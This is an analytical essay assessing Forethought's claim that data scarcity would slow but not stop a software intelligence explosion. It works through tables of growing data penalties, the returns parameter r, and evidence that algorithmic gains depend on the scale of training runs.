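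The examples show that a method can work in a new subject, but they don't show that it will need little data there. AlphaZero played an enormous number of games to learn Go, and Transformers need large datasets for images as well as text. The human brain is a better example of learning a new subject from little data, because people learn subjects their ancestors never encountered, such as algebra, from a few years of lessons.

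### A constant penalty or a growing one

Forethought concludes that these problems would slow a software intelligence explosion but would be unlikely to stop it from accelerating, and that it would be surprising if they more than doubled the time it takes. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it depends mostly on the claim that learning without human examples makes each step beyond human level harder by about the same amount.

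The table tests this with an AI whose steps would take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months if data didn't slow it down. A growing penalty multiplies the time for the first step by the number shown, the time for the second by its square, and so on. Times are in months.

| Step | No penalty | Constant 50% penalty | Penalty grows 1.2 times per step | Grows 1.5 times | Grows 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
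| 1 | 12 | 18 | 14.4 | 18 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 11.5 | 18 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 9.2 | 18 | 31.1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 18 | 37.3 |

Forethought's arithmetic is right. A constant penalty makes every step take 50% longer, but each step is still a third shorter than the last. The acceleration could pause when the penalty first appeared, so that if it began at the second step, for example, the steps would take 12, 12 and 8 months. If the penalty grew by a factor of 1.2 at each step, the steps would still get shorter. At a factor of 1.5 they would stop getting shorter, and above 1.5 each step would take longer than the last.

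If each step is one doubling of software, the critical number is 2^(1 − 1/r), and steps that shrink by a third correspond to an r of about 2.4. The next table gives the critical number for several values of r.

| r | Growth in the penalty per doubling that ends acceleration | Size of that penalty after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.07 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.4 | 1.22 times | 7 times |
| 2.4 | 1.50 times | 57 times |
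| 4 | 1.68 times | 181 times |

If r is 2.4, the lack of data would have to make research 57 times slower after ten doublings to prevent acceleration. If r is 1.4, which is Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, a sevenfold slowdown would be enough. Forethought's claim is therefore much easier to defend at the top of Eth and Davidson's range than at the bottom, where a slowdown that grew by only a few per cent per doubling would prevent acceleration.

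The penalty for missing literature seems more likely to stay constant or shrink than to grow. Each generation of AI would leave behind code, experiments and explanations that the next could learn from, and any improvement in sample efficiency would reduce the penalty for every later technique. The penalty could grow for a while if the AI invented things faster than it could write about them, because each invention would build on others that it only half understood. But the lab could then pause to generate more examples.

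Where a computer can check the result, better models can build harder tasks, so the penalty for data quality should stay about the same relative to their abilities. But the penalty could grow where success depends on judgement. As projects became more ambitious, an AI's choice of research direction might take longer to prove right or wrong, and people would become less able to spot its mistakes. Errors in its data could then build up from one generation to the next. A verifier that is reliable on easy tasks can accept more wrong answers than right ones when tasks are very hard, as the earlier example with a 2% pass rate showed.

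A steady penalty is the better guess for research questions that experiments can settle, but it is still a guess because no AI has yet gone through even one of these steps without people.

### Gains that depend on larger training runs

The best evidence against a software intelligence explosion concerns r itself. Many algorithmic improvements are "scale-dependent", meaning they save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. During a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips would hardly grow, so the AI would miss much of this benefit.

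*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, measured how the gains from AI innovations change with the scale of training. Compared with the older LSTM design, the Transformer cut the computing power needed about sixfold in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold in runs of 10¹⁷. The researchers' summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reports that most of the other innovations they tested had small benefits that didn't grow with scale.

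*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, given how much training runs grew, but would have become only 155 times as efficient if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and almost all of the gain comes from one invention, the Transformer. The paper may understate the effect of scale, because it counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, as a fixed twofold gain. Later studies found larger gains that increase with scale.

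If efficiency grows half as fast when computing power is fixed, r is halved too. An r of 2.4 would fall to 1.2, leaving hardly any room for a growing data penalty. An r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and progress would slow down even with perfect data. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the true effect is probably much smaller. The paper compares algorithms across eight years, during which training runs grew enormously. An AI company is more likely to compare this year's algorithms with last year's. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the company reports a 3.3-fold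 gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should instead train a model with the new algorithms using only 10²⁵ operations. If the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the real gain is 2.5-fold. With these numbers, r would fall by about a quarter instead of a half.

Companies could settle this by publishing the second calculation, as Davidson asks them to. But that wouldn't show whether researchers could have found the new algorithms without larger experiments, because a method that helps only in large runs is difficult to notice in small ones. However, if an explosion began with more powerful hardware, useful algorithms that nobody can find today might be available, so scale dependence is only partly evidence against an explosion.

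This is mainly a limit of computing power. These algorithms do best in larger training runs, which a lab with the same chips couldn't carry out even with unlimited data. But one important gain in the MIT estimate does depend on data. It comes from following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train on more tokens for each parameter, which reduces the computation needed by tenfold or more at the largest scales but hardly at all at 10²⁰ operations. A lab short of good text couldn't fully follow that advice.

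Eth and Davidson think an AI could partly get around the limit on computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But as models improve, the smallest useful experiment may need more computing power, and each new generation could still take months to train.

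The critics' case is strongest when they combine the two limits, because producing better data also takes computing power. An AI that thinks for a long time to write a good example, or tests a new technique in thousands of settings, uses chips that could have run other experiments. If producing data always took half of a lab's computing power, and progress were proportional to the rest, every step would take twice as long, which is about the most delay that Forethought expects.

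For the penalty to grow 1.5 times at every step, the share left for other research would have to fall to 67%, then 44%, then 30%. Each step would also make the AI cheaper to run, so the thinking and testing behind its data would have to grow even faster than these shares suggest. Such fast growth is hard to imagine for code that a test can check in seconds, but easier to imagine for choices between research projects, if the only way to learn which was better is to carry out both.
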